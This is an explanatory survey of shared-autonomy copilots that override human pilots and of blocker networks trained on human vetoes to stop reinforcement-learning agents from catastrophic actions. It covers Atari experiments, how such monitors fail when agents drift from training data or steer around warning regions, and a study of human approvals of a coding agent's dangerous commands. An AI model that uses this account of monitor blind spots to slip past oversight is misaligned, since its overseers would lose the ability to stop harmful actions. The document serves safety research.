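In *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions*, clinicians chose when to hand over control, and full delegation earned one of the highest usability scores. A clinician guiding an instrument through a blood vessel usually has time to make that choice, but the pilot of a falling spacecraft doesn't, so a copilot meant to prevent a crash needs its own rule for when to overrule the pilot. Yoneda's diffusion copilot has no such rule. It reworks the pilot's command at every step, even when the command was already right.

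Constant assistance can make a skilled pilot perform much worse. In Reacher, a simulated task, the pilot applies torque to the two joints of a robot arm to bring its fingertip to a randomly placed target. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, Brandon McMahan and three colleagues at UCLA paired a diffusion copilot with an expert program that hit 18.8 targets a minute on its own. With the copilot always active, the expert hit none. The researchers suspect that the copilot, which does not observe the target, could not infer its exact position from the pilot's commands. They used the noise setting that had worked best in Yoneda's experiments, so lighter noise might have done less damage. In Lunar Lander, constant assistance did less harm, reducing the expert's landing rate from 100% to 93.3%.

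Constant help can also reduce users' sense of control. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* cites research on assistive robots where more autonomy reliably improved success and efficiency but made people feel less in control. A selective copilot is meant to avoid both problems by leaving most commands alone and replacing one only when some condition holds.

### Budgets and penalties

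Tan and colleagues limit how often the copilot overrides, and they offer three ways to do it.

With a hard budget, the copilot starts each episode with a fixed number of overrides, say 100. Once it has used them all, the machine carries out whatever the pilot commands. The number remaining is part of the copilot's state, so the copilot can learn to save some for the landing. During training, it loses reward whenever it tries to override with none left. In a Lunar Lander episode that runs its full 1,000 steps, a budget of 100 guarantees that the pilot controls at least 900.

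A fixed penalty subtracts $\lambda$ from the reward at every step on which the copilot's action differs from the pilot's, without capping overrides. The copilot therefore learns to override only when it expects to gain more than $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 5, overriding is worthwhile to prevent a crash that loses 100 points, but not to save a little fuel. The value-threshold rule has no such fixed margin, because its cutoff changes with the value of the worst available action.

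Tan and colleagues illustrate the effect in a small grid where reaching the target earns 10 points and stepping into water loses 10. When the penalty for overriding was high, the copilot overrode the simulated human only when they were about to enter the water. When the penalty was lower, it also redirected them toward the target.

The difficulty is choosing $\lambda$. A penalty of 5 is severe in a game worth 10 points and trivial in one worth 10,000. In the third method, the user sets a limit on overrides and the training process finds the penalty. The problem becomes

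$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\mathbf{1}[a_t\neq a^h_t]\Big]\le c,$$

where $\pi$ is the copilot's policy and $c$ is the permitted number of overrides in an episode. Schaff and Walter's residual copilot solves the reverse problem, minimising its corrections while keeping the reward above a floor.

A Lagrangian, a standard device for problems with constraints, turns the limit into a price:

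$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\Big(c-\sum_t\mathbf{1}[a_t\neq a^h_t]\Big)\Big].$$

When the copilot exceeds the limit, the inner bracket is negative, and the minimisation pushes $\lambda$ up. Below the limit, $\lambda$ falls. To avoid waiting for the end of an episode, Tan and colleagues replace the total $c$ with a permitted rate $c'$ and adjust the penalty after every step:

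$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\eta\,\big(\mathbf{1}[a_t\neq a^h_t]-c'\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the permitted rate is 0.1 and $\eta$ is 0.01. Each override raises the penalty by 0.009, and each step without one lowers it by 0.001. A copilot that overrides on 30 steps out of 100 raises the penalty by 0.27 − 0.07 = 0.20. If it overrides on 10, the changes cancel.

In practice, copilots trained this way tended to override often even when the researchers set the permitted rate at 0, 0.1 or 0.2, because training still favoured overriding whenever the expected gain exceeded the current penalty. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't serve a user who wants very few overrides.

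### Results against the value-threshold copilot

Tan and colleagues compared their methods with the 2018 copilot using four simulated pilots in Lunar Lander and one in the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* They trained ten copilots at each setting and tested each one for 100 episodes. Because every method can earn more reward by overriding the pilot more often, they compared rewards at the same override rate.

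The fixed penalty did best, reaching the optimal reward with the fewest overrides and beating the 2018 copilot in almost every case. In Mario, it came close to the optimum while overriding on 21% of steps. The self-adjusting penalty performed about as well as the 2018 copilot and did not require the user to tune a tolerance.

The hard budget also roughly matched the 2018 copilot with three of the Lunar Lander pilots, but it did extremely badly with the laggy pilot, which took far more steps to finish an episode and so needed a larger budget. Limiting the total number of overrides in an episode allows fewer per step when the episode is long, and the pilots who need the most help may also be the slowest.

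The copilots also differed in where they overrode the pilot. The sensor pilot steers toward the pad and fires no engine when directly above it. Copilots trained with either kind of penalty overrode mostly while the pilot was firing a side engine, and did not intervene above the pad until the craft was near the ground. The 2018 copilot overrode at a similar rate but also did so unnecessarily above the pad.

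All of these pilots were programs, and each copilot trained with the pilot it would later assist. A copilot that has learned when one pilot makes mistakes may misjudge another, and Tan and colleagues leave testing this to future work. The Mario result is also weak evidence that a copilot can help with a goal only the pilot knows. The flag is always at the far end of the level and the copilot receives the screen image, so a good enough copilot could play alone, though the penalty gives it a reason to leave most of the playing to the pilot.

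### Overriding only when every goal agrees

Interventional diffusion assistance (IDA) overrides the pilot when the pilot's command is worse than the copilot's for every goal the pilot might have. For example, it would let a driver turn left, because the driver may want something on the left, but it would override a driver heading into a wall, which is a mistake whatever the destination. IDA sets no limit on how often the copilot intervenes and no penalty for intervening.

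To build the system, McMahan and colleagues first train an expert program that knows the goal. The expert's Q-values estimate how good any action is for any given goal. The expert also generates 10 million examples of states and actions. The researchers delete the goals from these examples and train a diffusion copilot on what remains.

In use, the system compares the copilot's action $a_c$ with the pilot's action $a_p$ for each goal in the set $G$ and calculates the copilot's advantage:

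$$A(\tilde s,a_c,a_p)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\operatorname{sign}\big(Q(\tilde s,a_c\mid g)-Q(\tilde s,a_p\mid g)\big).$$

Here $\tilde s$ is the state without the goal, and each term is +1 if the copilot's action is better for that goal and −1 if it is worse. The copilot overrides the pilot only when $A=1$.

The team's version of Lunar Lander has nine possible landing sites. Suppose the pilot steers hard left but the copilot would level off. If levelling off is better for eight sites and worse for the one on the far left, the advantage is (8 − 1)/9 = 7/9, or about 0.78, and the pilot's command goes through. If the craft is about to flip over, levelling off is better for all nine sites, so the advantage is 9/9 = 1 and the copilot overrides the pilot.

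The formula keeps only the sign of each difference, so the size of a mistake has no effect. The pilot keeps control if the copilot's action is far better for eight sites and slightly worse for the ninth, but the copilot overrides if its action is only slightly better for all nine. A penalty would normally prevent that override.

The rule also ignores what the pilot has been doing. After two seconds of steady flight to the left, the far-right site is an unlikely goal, but it can still block an override. McMahan and colleagues suggest giving less weight to unlikely goals. This would let the copilot help more, but it would also bring back the risk of helping the pilot toward the wrong site, which the unanimous rule largely avoids.

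When the pilot's goal could be anywhere in a continuous area, the system samples 1,000 candidate goals. Checking them takes about 3 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, well within the 20 milliseconds between Lunar Lander steps.

### What IDA's theorem covers

McMahan and colleagues prove that IDA does at least as well as the pilot alone when the pilot is near-optimal, and at least as well as an always-active copilot when the pilot is very poor.

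The first part holds because when the pilot takes the best action for their goal, no other action can be better for that goal, so the advantage never reaches 1. This protects a skilled pilot even from a terrible copilot. In Reacher, the copilot that had reduced the expert to zero targets a minute did no harm under IDA's rule, and the expert again hit 18.8.

The second part holds only for a pilot whose commands are bad for every possible goal. It assumes that the copilot will almost always override a pilot whose actions are very bad for the true goal, but the rule does not override a pilot flying confidently toward the wrong site, because those actions are good for another goal. The proof omits this case because it treats every step without an override as one on which the copilot's action was no better for any goal. In the 7/9 example, there was no override even though the copilot's action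 was better for eight goals.

Most people fall between the two extremes. For them the proof only limits how much reward the pilot can lose by using IDA:

$$J(\pi_p)-J(\pi_I)\ \le\ \frac{\gamma^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,R\,D\,\beta,$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward with later rewards discounted, $\pi_I$ is the combined system and $\pi_p$ the pilot alone. $R$ is the range of possible rewards on one step, $\beta$ is a weighted override rate, and $D$ measures how differently the pilot and copilot act, on a scale from 0 to 2.

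At a typical discount factor of 0.99, the fraction equals $99^2=9{,}801$. The total rewards of any two policies can differ by at most $100R$, because $1/(1-0.99)=100$. The bound is therefore informative only if $\beta D$ is below about 0.01. If $D$ is 1, for example, the weighted override rate must be about 1% or less. IDA may still help an average pilot, but the evidence has to come from experiments.

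The rule also depends on the expert's Q-values, which estimate how well the flight will go if the expert does the rest of the flying. Dropping fast and braking late can score well because the expert would brake in time. A novice might not, so the rule could let the novice's fast descent continue until recovery is difficult.

The estimates must also be accurate in the positions that novices get into and experts avoid. McMahan and colleagues had to start the expert's training episodes from random states because its Q-values were otherwise poor in unfamiliar situations. Training such an expert requires a simulator, although they suggest that recorded demonstrations might provide the Q-values instead.

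### Experiments with simulated pilots and people

IDA roughly doubled the noisy pilot's score in Reacher, from 1.6 to 3.3 targets a minute, but barely changed the laggy pilot's, from 8.5 to 8.7. Both pilots scored zero when the same copilot was always active.

The team also tested IDA without giving it the true set of goals. When the system used invented goals near the arm's next position, the expert's score fell from 18.8 to 18.0. In a version with targets in only one quarter of the workspace, and with Q-values learned from five fixed targets, the score fell from 19.05 to 17.9. These drops are small and may be due to chance, but the theorem's protection depends on the right goals and accurate Q-values.

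In Lunar Lander, McMahan and colleagues compared IDA's override rule with Tan's penalty, using the same simple type of copilot network for both. The noisy pilot landed successfully in 21% of episodes when flying alone, 58% with the penalty and 83% with IDA's rule. The laggy pilot's rates were 61%, 76% and 96%. IDA's rule also led to fewer crashes. But the comparison doesn't include how often each copilot overrode the pilot, which the penalty is meant to reduce, so it doesn't show which method gains more from each override.

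Eight people with no experience of the game then flew the lander with two joysticks. Each played 90 episodes alone, 90 with the always-active copilot and 90 with IDA, in blocks of 30. They were not told which system was on.

| Outcome | Alone | Constant copilot | IDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landed at the goal | 14.0% | 68.2% | 91.7% |
| Crashed or flew out of bounds | 85.8% | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| Ran out of time | 0.0% | 13.8% | 0.1% |
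| Landed elsewhere | 0.2% | 14.4% | 0.0% |

The constant copilot was the best at preventing crashes, but 28.2% of its episodes ended with the craft undamaged and the task incomplete, because it was still in the air after 30 seconds or had landed in the wrong place. IDA almost eliminated both failures, though its crash rate was more than twice as high. That trade-off is good in a game, but the owner of an expensive drone might prefer the copilot that crashes less, even if it sometimes fails to land.

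IDA overrode most often at the start of an episode, when the game gives the craft a random shove, and again near touchdown, where speed and angle matter most. This fits the idea behind the rule, since spinning out of control or hitting the ground too hard is bad at any landing site.

Participants also rated each block from 1 to 5. They found the task easier with IDA than with the constant copilot and felt more in control. They rated their own influence on the craft's path about as high with IDA as when flying alone, though such ratings need not match how much of the flying they did. The study describes each sequence of blocks as solo flight, then the constant copilot, then IDA. If the order never changed, practice would have given IDA some advantage, although each person went through the sequence three times.

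None of the human participants tried a budget or a penalty, so the evidence that IDA outperforms Tan's penalty comes only from simulated pilots. Tests with people do support its advantage over a constant copilot.

### Should every override cost the same?

McMahan and colleagues object that a penalty on overrides penalizes useful ones as much as needless ones. They think a copilot should be penalized only for overrides the pilot didn't need. They also point out that Tan's copilot has to train with a model of the particular pilot, whereas IDA's override rule is trained once and then works with anyone. An expert would still be overridden less often than a novice because the expert makes fewer mistakes.

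The objection is only partly right. The penalty is the same for every override, but the copilot weighs it against the override's benefit, so preventing a crash is still worthwhile at any reasonable penalty. The penalty removes overrides with small benefits, and whether that is a loss depends on how much the pilot minds being overruled. Someone playing a game for fun may want to make small mistakes. For that person, even a helpful override has a downside, which IDA's rule cannot take into account.

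Unlike IDA or a penalty, a budget guarantees a cap on how many steps the copilot can overrule. If a poor pilot's every command were worse than the copilot's for all nine landing sites, IDA would overrule the pilot at every step. With a budget of 100, the copilot would overrule the same pilot for 100 steps and then leave the pilot to fly alone, perhaps just above the ground. The cap protects the pilot's authority but puts the craft at risk. A designer could add a budget to IDA's rule, but neither study tried it.

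Counting steps may also be the wrong way to measure how much overrides disrupt the pilot. A single override lasting 50 steps incurs the same penalty as 50 separate one-step overrides, although the second pattern would probably be much more confusing to fly with. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) instead has the human and the machine take turns in control, and assigns a cost to each request to switch, to reflect the attention and risk involved. In a simulated task of keeping a quadrotor at the right altitude, this method had a lower total cost than leaving either party in charge throughout.

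*Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (2025) keeps a penalty on the strength of the controller's input but varies it with the driver and traffic. The designer sets a higher penalty for cautious drivers or dense traffic and a lower one for aggressive drivers or open roads. This answers part of the objection to a uniform penalty, since assistance is penalized less where the designer expects it to be more useful. In the same conditions, however, the penalty still does not depend on whether a correction is good or bad.

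### Newer rules for overriding

Farhadi and colleagues tested IDA against their belief-based blending copilot in 2026. Besides the cursor study with people, they ran a simulated pick-and-place task with three similar bins, obstacles and a simulated pilot. IDA succeeded in 68% of attempts, the 2018 copilot in 74% and the blending copilot in 86%. IDA also took the longest and had the most collisions. Farhadi and colleagues attribute IDA's difficulties to the ambiguous target. This explanation is likely given IDA's rule, because guiding the arm toward one bin usually makes things worse for the other two. IDA's copilot can therefore prevent general mistakes but can do little to help with the final approach to a bin.

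In a version of Reacher with three targets and an obstacle, a noisy simulated pilot hit 2.4 targets a minute alone, 3.7 with IDA and 4.8 with the blending copilot. The researchers tuned an override threshold for IDA in this test, although its original rule has no threshold and requires all goals to agree. They attribute their copilot's lead to blending, which smooths out rapid noise better than switching between two sources of commands.

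Their copilot also supports the case for penalties. Its training reward subtracts 1.5 times the square of the assistance weight, so the penalty is 0.06 at a weight of 0.2 and 1.5 under full machine control. Without the penalty, the copilot helped too much and its final performance fell. A squared penalty suits blending better than Tan's. Any weight above zero changes almost every command, so a rule that counts changed commands would treat a slight nudge and a complete override alike.

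Other recent systems base overrides on safety instead of on which action has the higher value. *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues, 2025) calculates the command closest to the user's that obeys a set of safety limits and leaves a safe command available at the next step. A user who stays within the limits keeps full control, even when steering inefficiently. In a simulated environment, 66 people (compared with eight for IDA) performed better with this help and reported a lower task load, more trust and a stronger feeling of control. The method needs someone to write down the safety limits beforehand.

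For cars, *Diffusion-SAFE* (2025) separates whether to step in from how much to change. One model predicts what the driver is about to do and triggers assistance if the prediction looks risky. A diffusion copilot then reworks the driver's plan into a safer one, and the amount of noise determines how far the new plan departs from the original. Control can therefore shift gradually, whereas IDA would switch it at once. *SAFe-Copilot* (2025) uses a vision-language model to select one of the two plans or merge them, based on the scene and the driver's apparent intention.

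Banik and Hovakimyan's system does not let the machine overrule the human. While the human is in control, the machine can ask to take over, but it gets control only if the human agrees. The human can take control back without the machine's consent. This gives the human the final say, but it doesn't protect a pilot who hasn't noticed the danger and so sees no reason to agree.

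## Blocker networks trained on human vetoes

Banik and Hovakimyan's machine can't fly without the pilot's consent, but when an agent is learning a task by itself, it proposes every action and the person can only refuse. Someone has to be ready to refuse from the start of training, because an agent that learns by trial and error usually learns that an action is disastrous by taking it. Most people can't watch every step for days, so researchers have trained blocker networks to copy the person's vetoes and take over the watching.

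### Why trial and error needs a first mistake

A Lunar Lander agent learns a low Q-value for "do nothing" only after some crashes. Before then, its estimates are close to arbitrary, and it has no basis for distinguishing a harmless untried action from a fatal one unless the action resembles one it has already tried. After a crash in the game, the agent loses 100 points and restarts, but a restart can't undo the harm when a car hits a pedestrian.

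Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, put this into mathematics. At each step $t$ the agent observes a situation $x_t$ and either takes an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor what to do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of getting through that step without an irreparable mistake, so the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is a product:

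$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely, so the total risk has to shrink. Most learning theory requires only that the average loss per step shrink, and an agent can meet that requirement while making serious mistakes forever.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking the mentor or become almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. The agent can safely ask less and less often only if an action that the mentor calls safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones, and the mentor's rule belongs to a class simple enough to learn. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that gradually becomes self-sufficient under similar assumptions. A blocker depends on much the same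 conditions, since it works only if a network can learn the overseer's rule from a limited number of examples.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) argue in *Trial without Error* that neither practising in a simulator nor first imitating a careful person is enough on its own to keep an agent safe while it learns. Simulators are bad at predicting how people will respond to a machine, and safety matters most in tasks involving people. An agent that starts from human demonstrations can still pick up dangerous behaviour when it continues learning by reinforcement.

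### Pruning actions with a lookup table

The idea of automating the vetoes came from a slightly earlier protocol. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with a grid in which reaching the goal earns 1 point and stepping into lava loses 200. If the agent tries to step into lava, the human withholds the action from the environment. The agent receives its old position as the next state, along with a reward of −200 or lower, but gets no signal that a person intervened.

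The program stores each pruned pair of state and action in a table. After the agent has tried every catastrophic action once, the program can use the table to prune without the human. The protocol works with any learning algorithm because it acts only on what passes between the agent and its environment.

The human also has to know what to prune. Abel and colleagues consider a person whose estimates $Q_H$ of the true Q-values are never wrong by more than $\beta$. The protocol keeps an action if

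$$Q_H(s,a)\ge\max_{a'}Q_H(s,a')-2\beta.$$

If the person misjudges each action's value by at most $\beta$, the best action can look at most $2\beta$ worse than the highest-rated one. The protocol keeps every action rated within $2\beta$ of the highest estimate, so it never removes the best action, and any action it permits is at most $4\beta$ worse than the best. With $\beta=5$, it keeps actions rated within 10 points of the highest estimate, and none of them is more than 20 points worse than the best. Reddy's value-threshold rule has no such fixed margin in points. The protocol's margin applies to one choice at a time, though, so the losses from a run of slightly bad choices can add up to more.

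Abel and colleagues tested pruning in Catcher, a simplified version of Pong, after adding a large penalty for moving the paddle too fast. A program enforced the speed limit in place of a person. After 400,000 actions, an unprotected agent played almost as well as the protected one, but its total score was about five times worse because of the points it lost while learning.

A lookup table is useless when the state is a camera image, since the same image almost never appears twice. Abel and colleagues proposed replacing the table with a classifier, but warned that the human might have to watch for a very long time and that the classifier would face different situations as the agent's behaviour changed. Saunders and colleagues, a group that included two of the same researchers, tried this and ran into both problems.

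### Training the blocker

In their scheme, Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning, a person first watches an untrained agent. The researchers slowed the game down, and two of them took turns as overseer for about 4.5 hours. At each step the overseer saw the state $s$ and the agent's proposed action $a$. The overseer let acceptable actions through. If an action would have caused a catastrophe, the overseer replaced it with a safe action $a^*$, and the agent received a penalty $r^*$ instead of the normal reward. The program saved every pair $(s,a)$ with a label recording whether the overseer had blocked the action.

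A catastrophe is any action that the overseer would find unacceptable even from a beginner, so nobody has to define catastrophes in advance. For example, hitting a pedestrian is a catastrophe, but driving too slowly is a mistake that a learner may make.

The researchers then paused the game and trained a convolutional neural network, a type commonly used for images, on the saved labels. The network took the screen image and the proposed action and produced a number between 0 and 1. The higher the number, the more likely the human would have blocked the action. When the network did well enough on labels held back from training, it replaced the human. The game went back to full speed, and the agent trained for another 12 to 24 hours with only the network blocking its actions.

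#### Setting the threshold

A classifier usually uses a cutoff of 0.5, which treats false alarms and misses as equally bad. In a blocker, a false alarm wastes one action, but a miss allows a catastrophe. If the known catastrophes score between 0.08 and 0.99, a cutoff of 0.5 lets some of them through. Lowering it to 0.05 blocks them all, along with every safe action that scores above 0.05.

Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a cutoff so low that the blocker stops too many actions for the agent to learn the game, then raising it until the agent can learn. This was enough for their experiments, but it doesn't show how often the blocker would miss catastrophes it hasn't seen before.

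Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, guarantee a limit on how often a warning system misses unsafe states. A person watches simulated quadcopter flights and stops any that look unsafe. The system compares each new state with the states at which the person stopped a flight, and raises an alert if they are similar enough. The cutoff for similarity comes from a ranking argument. If a new unsafe state comes from the same distribution as the $N$ recorded ones, it is equally likely to take any of the $N+1$ places in a ranking from most typical to least typical. The chance that it comes last is $1/(N+1)$, which is the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee. With 25 recorded errors the limit is 3.8%, and with 120 it is 0.8%. The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of recordings, so a particular warning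 system may do somewhat worse.

Other robot monitors limit false alarms rather than missed failures. The method in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) does this on the grounds that people can't use a system that keeps raising false alarms, and it doesn't guarantee catching failures. Guaranteeing a limit on missed failures would also have required data on failures, or assumptions about what they look like, and robots that already work fairly well provide little such data.

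#### The penalty and the substitute action

The penalty is meant to stop the agent from proposing a blocked action again. Without it, the agent would propose a blocked action, see the result of the safe substitute, and learn that the blocked action was good. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the total reward the agent could earn in an episode, so later rewards could not make up for a catastrophe. This was not possible in Space Invaders, where the learning algorithm clipped every reward to +1 or −1.

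A blocked action also has to be replaced. Ideally the blocker would learn the human's substitutes as well as the vetoes, but Saunders and colleagues avoided this harder problem. In Pong the substitute was always "up", and in Space Invaders it was the agent's own action without the shot. In Road Runner the agent received its penalty and chose again until the blocker allowed its choice. To keep the agent from running out of choices, the blocker always allowed the action it scored as least likely to be catastrophic, even if every action was dangerous.

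Fixed substitutes work only for what Saunders and colleagues call locally avoidable catastrophes, which can be prevented by changing course at the last moment. For example, a Pong paddle about to enter a forbidden zone can move up. Losing a point in Pong is not locally avoidable, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. Neither is a crash in a fast, heavy car, which needs to brake long before it reaches the obstacle. The researchers chose only locally avoidable catastrophes for their experiments, so the overseers needed no skill at the games. Later blockers, such as those in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) and *Look Before You Leap* (2021), work alongside a learned model that predicts an action's consequences. Shields refuse actions by formal rules.

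### Results in three Atari games

Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers picked an outcome in each game and treated it as one. Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 in every game. These are the 2017 results:

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result under the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
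| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on level 1 | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, but the agent still died once every 10,000 frames. There are more varied ways to lose a life than to enter a fixed strip of the screen, so the blocker had a harder rule to learn from a similar amount of human oversight.

The blocker did not noticeably hinder learning. Blocked agents improved faster and scored much better than an agent that received the same kind of penalty for catastrophes but whose actions were never blocked.

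In Pong, the blocker also stopped every catastrophe by three kinds of agent it had not trained with: agents with other network designs, an agent using a different learning algorithm, and an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. A team could therefore collect the human labels once and then try out many agents. But Pong is an easy case, because the forbidden zone looks the same whichever agent is playing.

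The Space Invaders experiment nearly failed because there were too few examples of the agent trying to shoot barriers. The agent starts on the left, and after the overseer had blocked it from shooting the left barrier a few times, it stayed to the left of all the barriers, where it received no penalties, and never tried to shoot the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that the overseer would have had to watch for 70 hours to collect those examples, so they started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right. They returned to the normal start once the overseer had finished watching.

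### Why the blocker has to stay on

Saunders and colleagues used a comparison agent to test whether the blocker could be switched off after enough penalties. A human first blocked all the agent's catastrophes, and afterwards the agent received only penalties. It learned to avoid catastrophes most of the time, but the rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the games.

The cause in Pong was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, had described how this undoes the effect of large penalties. Once an agent has learned to avoid a disaster, it stops producing examples of it. The old examples drop out of its stored experience or become a tiny share of it, and further training no longer keeps the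 agent's estimate of the disastrous action's value low. Eventually the agent tries that action again. Saunders pointed out in *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020) that the number of disasters therefore has no limit, since this can repeat for as long as training lasts.

The catastrophes may also have come from the agent choosing some actions at random, which would cause one occasionally even if the agent had forgotten nothing. To separate the two explanations, the researchers counted the catastrophes per episode attempted by the Pong agent trained under the blocker, with random actions on or off and with learning on or off.

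| How the agent chooses | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Partly at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always its top-rated action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness while the agent was still learning made the attempts more frequent, probably because an agent that always takes its top-rated action will repeat a bad action every time if forgetting has made it the top-rated one. Switching off learning reduced the attempts in both rows. In a regular agent that had already mastered Pong, the probability of taking a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten.

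The blocker can't forget in this way because its weights stay fixed after training, while the agent's keep changing. Lipton and colleagues' remedy was a separate network that predicts approaching disaster and lowers the agent's reward. They protected it from forgetting by storing dangerous states separately and drawing half of every training batch from them. Unlike a blocker, which learns from disasters that a human prevented, that network learns from disasters that have already happened.

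Agents can still forget earlier skills when they learn new ones. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned four parking tasks in sequence, with 500,000 steps on each. Agents trained with two of the algorithms lost their skill at perpendicular parking after moving on to diagonal parking. Keeping earlier experience in the training data preserved the skill until new data displaced that experience.

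### When the agent leaves the training data

A fixed blocker doesn't forget what it has learned, but it can't adapt to new situations. The first Road Runner blocker worked well early in training, when deaths were rare. After about 16 million frames, the agent began to reach states unlike those in the blocker's training data. The blocker failed to detect the danger in those states, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

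Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the blocker. Retraining it on the corrected labels cut the average death rate by a factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, which suggests that ordinary labelling mistakes had caused many of the earlier deaths. They propose having the human label more frames as the agent's behaviour changes, but they did not test this.

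Guarantees have the same problem. Feldman and colleagues tested their warning region on a simulated quadcopter controller that crashed in 52% of flights. When they barred the controller from entering the region, it still crashed in 32%, and the crashes moved to the corners of the obstacles, which the region did not cover. The ranking argument assumes that future errors resemble past ones, which stops being true when the controller steers around the past errors. An agent that learns to avoid a blocker's penalties breaks the assumption in much the same way.

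Learning a person's judgment from few examples is difficult even without such a shift. In *When, Where, and What to Correct*, Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026) collected 8 to 10 robot runs per task in which a person made occasional corrections, then trained a classifier to predict when a correction was about to begin. When the task was inserting a marker into a groove, the classifier identified 17 of 36 corrections in runs held back from training. That was good enough for switching on a learned correction, but a blocker that missed more than half of all catastrophes would be of little use.

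In the same study, a classifier trained on states from during the corrections never activated in 10 runs without a human, because the person's movements had already changed what those states looked like. A classifier trained on the five states before each correction activated in all 10. Saunders and colleagues' labels avoid this problem because each applies to an action the agent has proposed but not yet carried out.

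The human's decisions may also be poor training data. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with a coding agent whose users normally approve its commands one by one. The company paid 1,053 people to use the agent and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, while an automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not risking their own code, which may have made them careless. Still, a blocker trained on their decisions would have learned to let most dangerous commands through. Saunders and colleagues' overseers had an easier job because they were researchers looking for one known event.

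### How much human time a blocker needs

The human's hours depend on how long each label takes and how many observations need one. If a label takes $t_{\text{human}}$ seconds and the training set contains $N_{\text{all}}$ observations, the total time is $C=t_{\text{human}}\times N_{\text{all}}$. Most observations are safe, however, and the blocker mainly needs examples of catastrophes. If it needs $N_{\text{cat}}$ of them, and the agent attempts one in every $\rho$ observations, then $N_{\text{all}}=\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}$ and

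$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}.$$

In Pong, each observation took the overseer 0.8 seconds, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations, and 120 examples were enough:

$$0.8\times166\times120=15{,}936\ \text{seconds}\approx4.4\ \text{hours}.$$

The rate was this high only because the agent was a beginner. After 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the zone, and attempts fell to about one in 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that had already learned this in a similar game, the same 120 examples would have taken

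$$0.8\times100{,}000\times120=9{,}600{,}000\ \text{seconds}\approx110\ \text{days}$$

of watching without a break. Faster labelling helps only so much. Saunders and colleagues put the human limit at about a tenth of a second per observation, which would still mean two weeks.

Human oversight also takes a long time when catastrophes appear late in a game. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms, the player can die by walking off a ledge. Agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and at 0.8 seconds per frame, a person would need two and a half years to watch those frames.

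However, the scheme saved human time in a game where it worked. In a shorter conference version of *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) report that labelling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took 4 hours, and that overseeing all 5 million frames of training would have taken 125 hours. At the same rate of 10,000 frames an hour, 5 million frames would take 500 hours. The 125-hour figure is right if each label covered four frames, which matches the agent's setting of one decision every four frames.

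#### What data-efficient learning has changed

Agents now learn some Atari games from far less experience. The common Atari 100k benchmark allows 100,000 interactions in each of 26 games, which *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) equates to about 1.85 hours of normal play per game. At 0.8 seconds per interaction, a person could check every action for one game in about 22 hours. For tasks like these, a human can now oversee all of training and may not need a blocker to take over.

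How well the agent plays after so little practice depends on the game. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), the best agent averaged 1,204.5 points in Alien (human reference score 7,128) and 291.9 in Amidar (human reference score 1,720). Agents beat the human score in some other games, and *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses the number of such games as a measure of progress.

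Training a blocker can also take more human time when the agent learns faster, as Saunders and colleagues warned in 2017. An agent that quickly learns to avoid catastrophes soon stops supplying examples of them. At one attempt per 100,000 observations, those 22 hours of checking would yield a single example. This matters little if learning stops when training ends, since the frozen Pong agent that always took its top-rated action attempted no catastrophes. But an agent that keeps learning on the job can forget how to avoid them, and its overseer would have almost no examples for training a blocker to take over.

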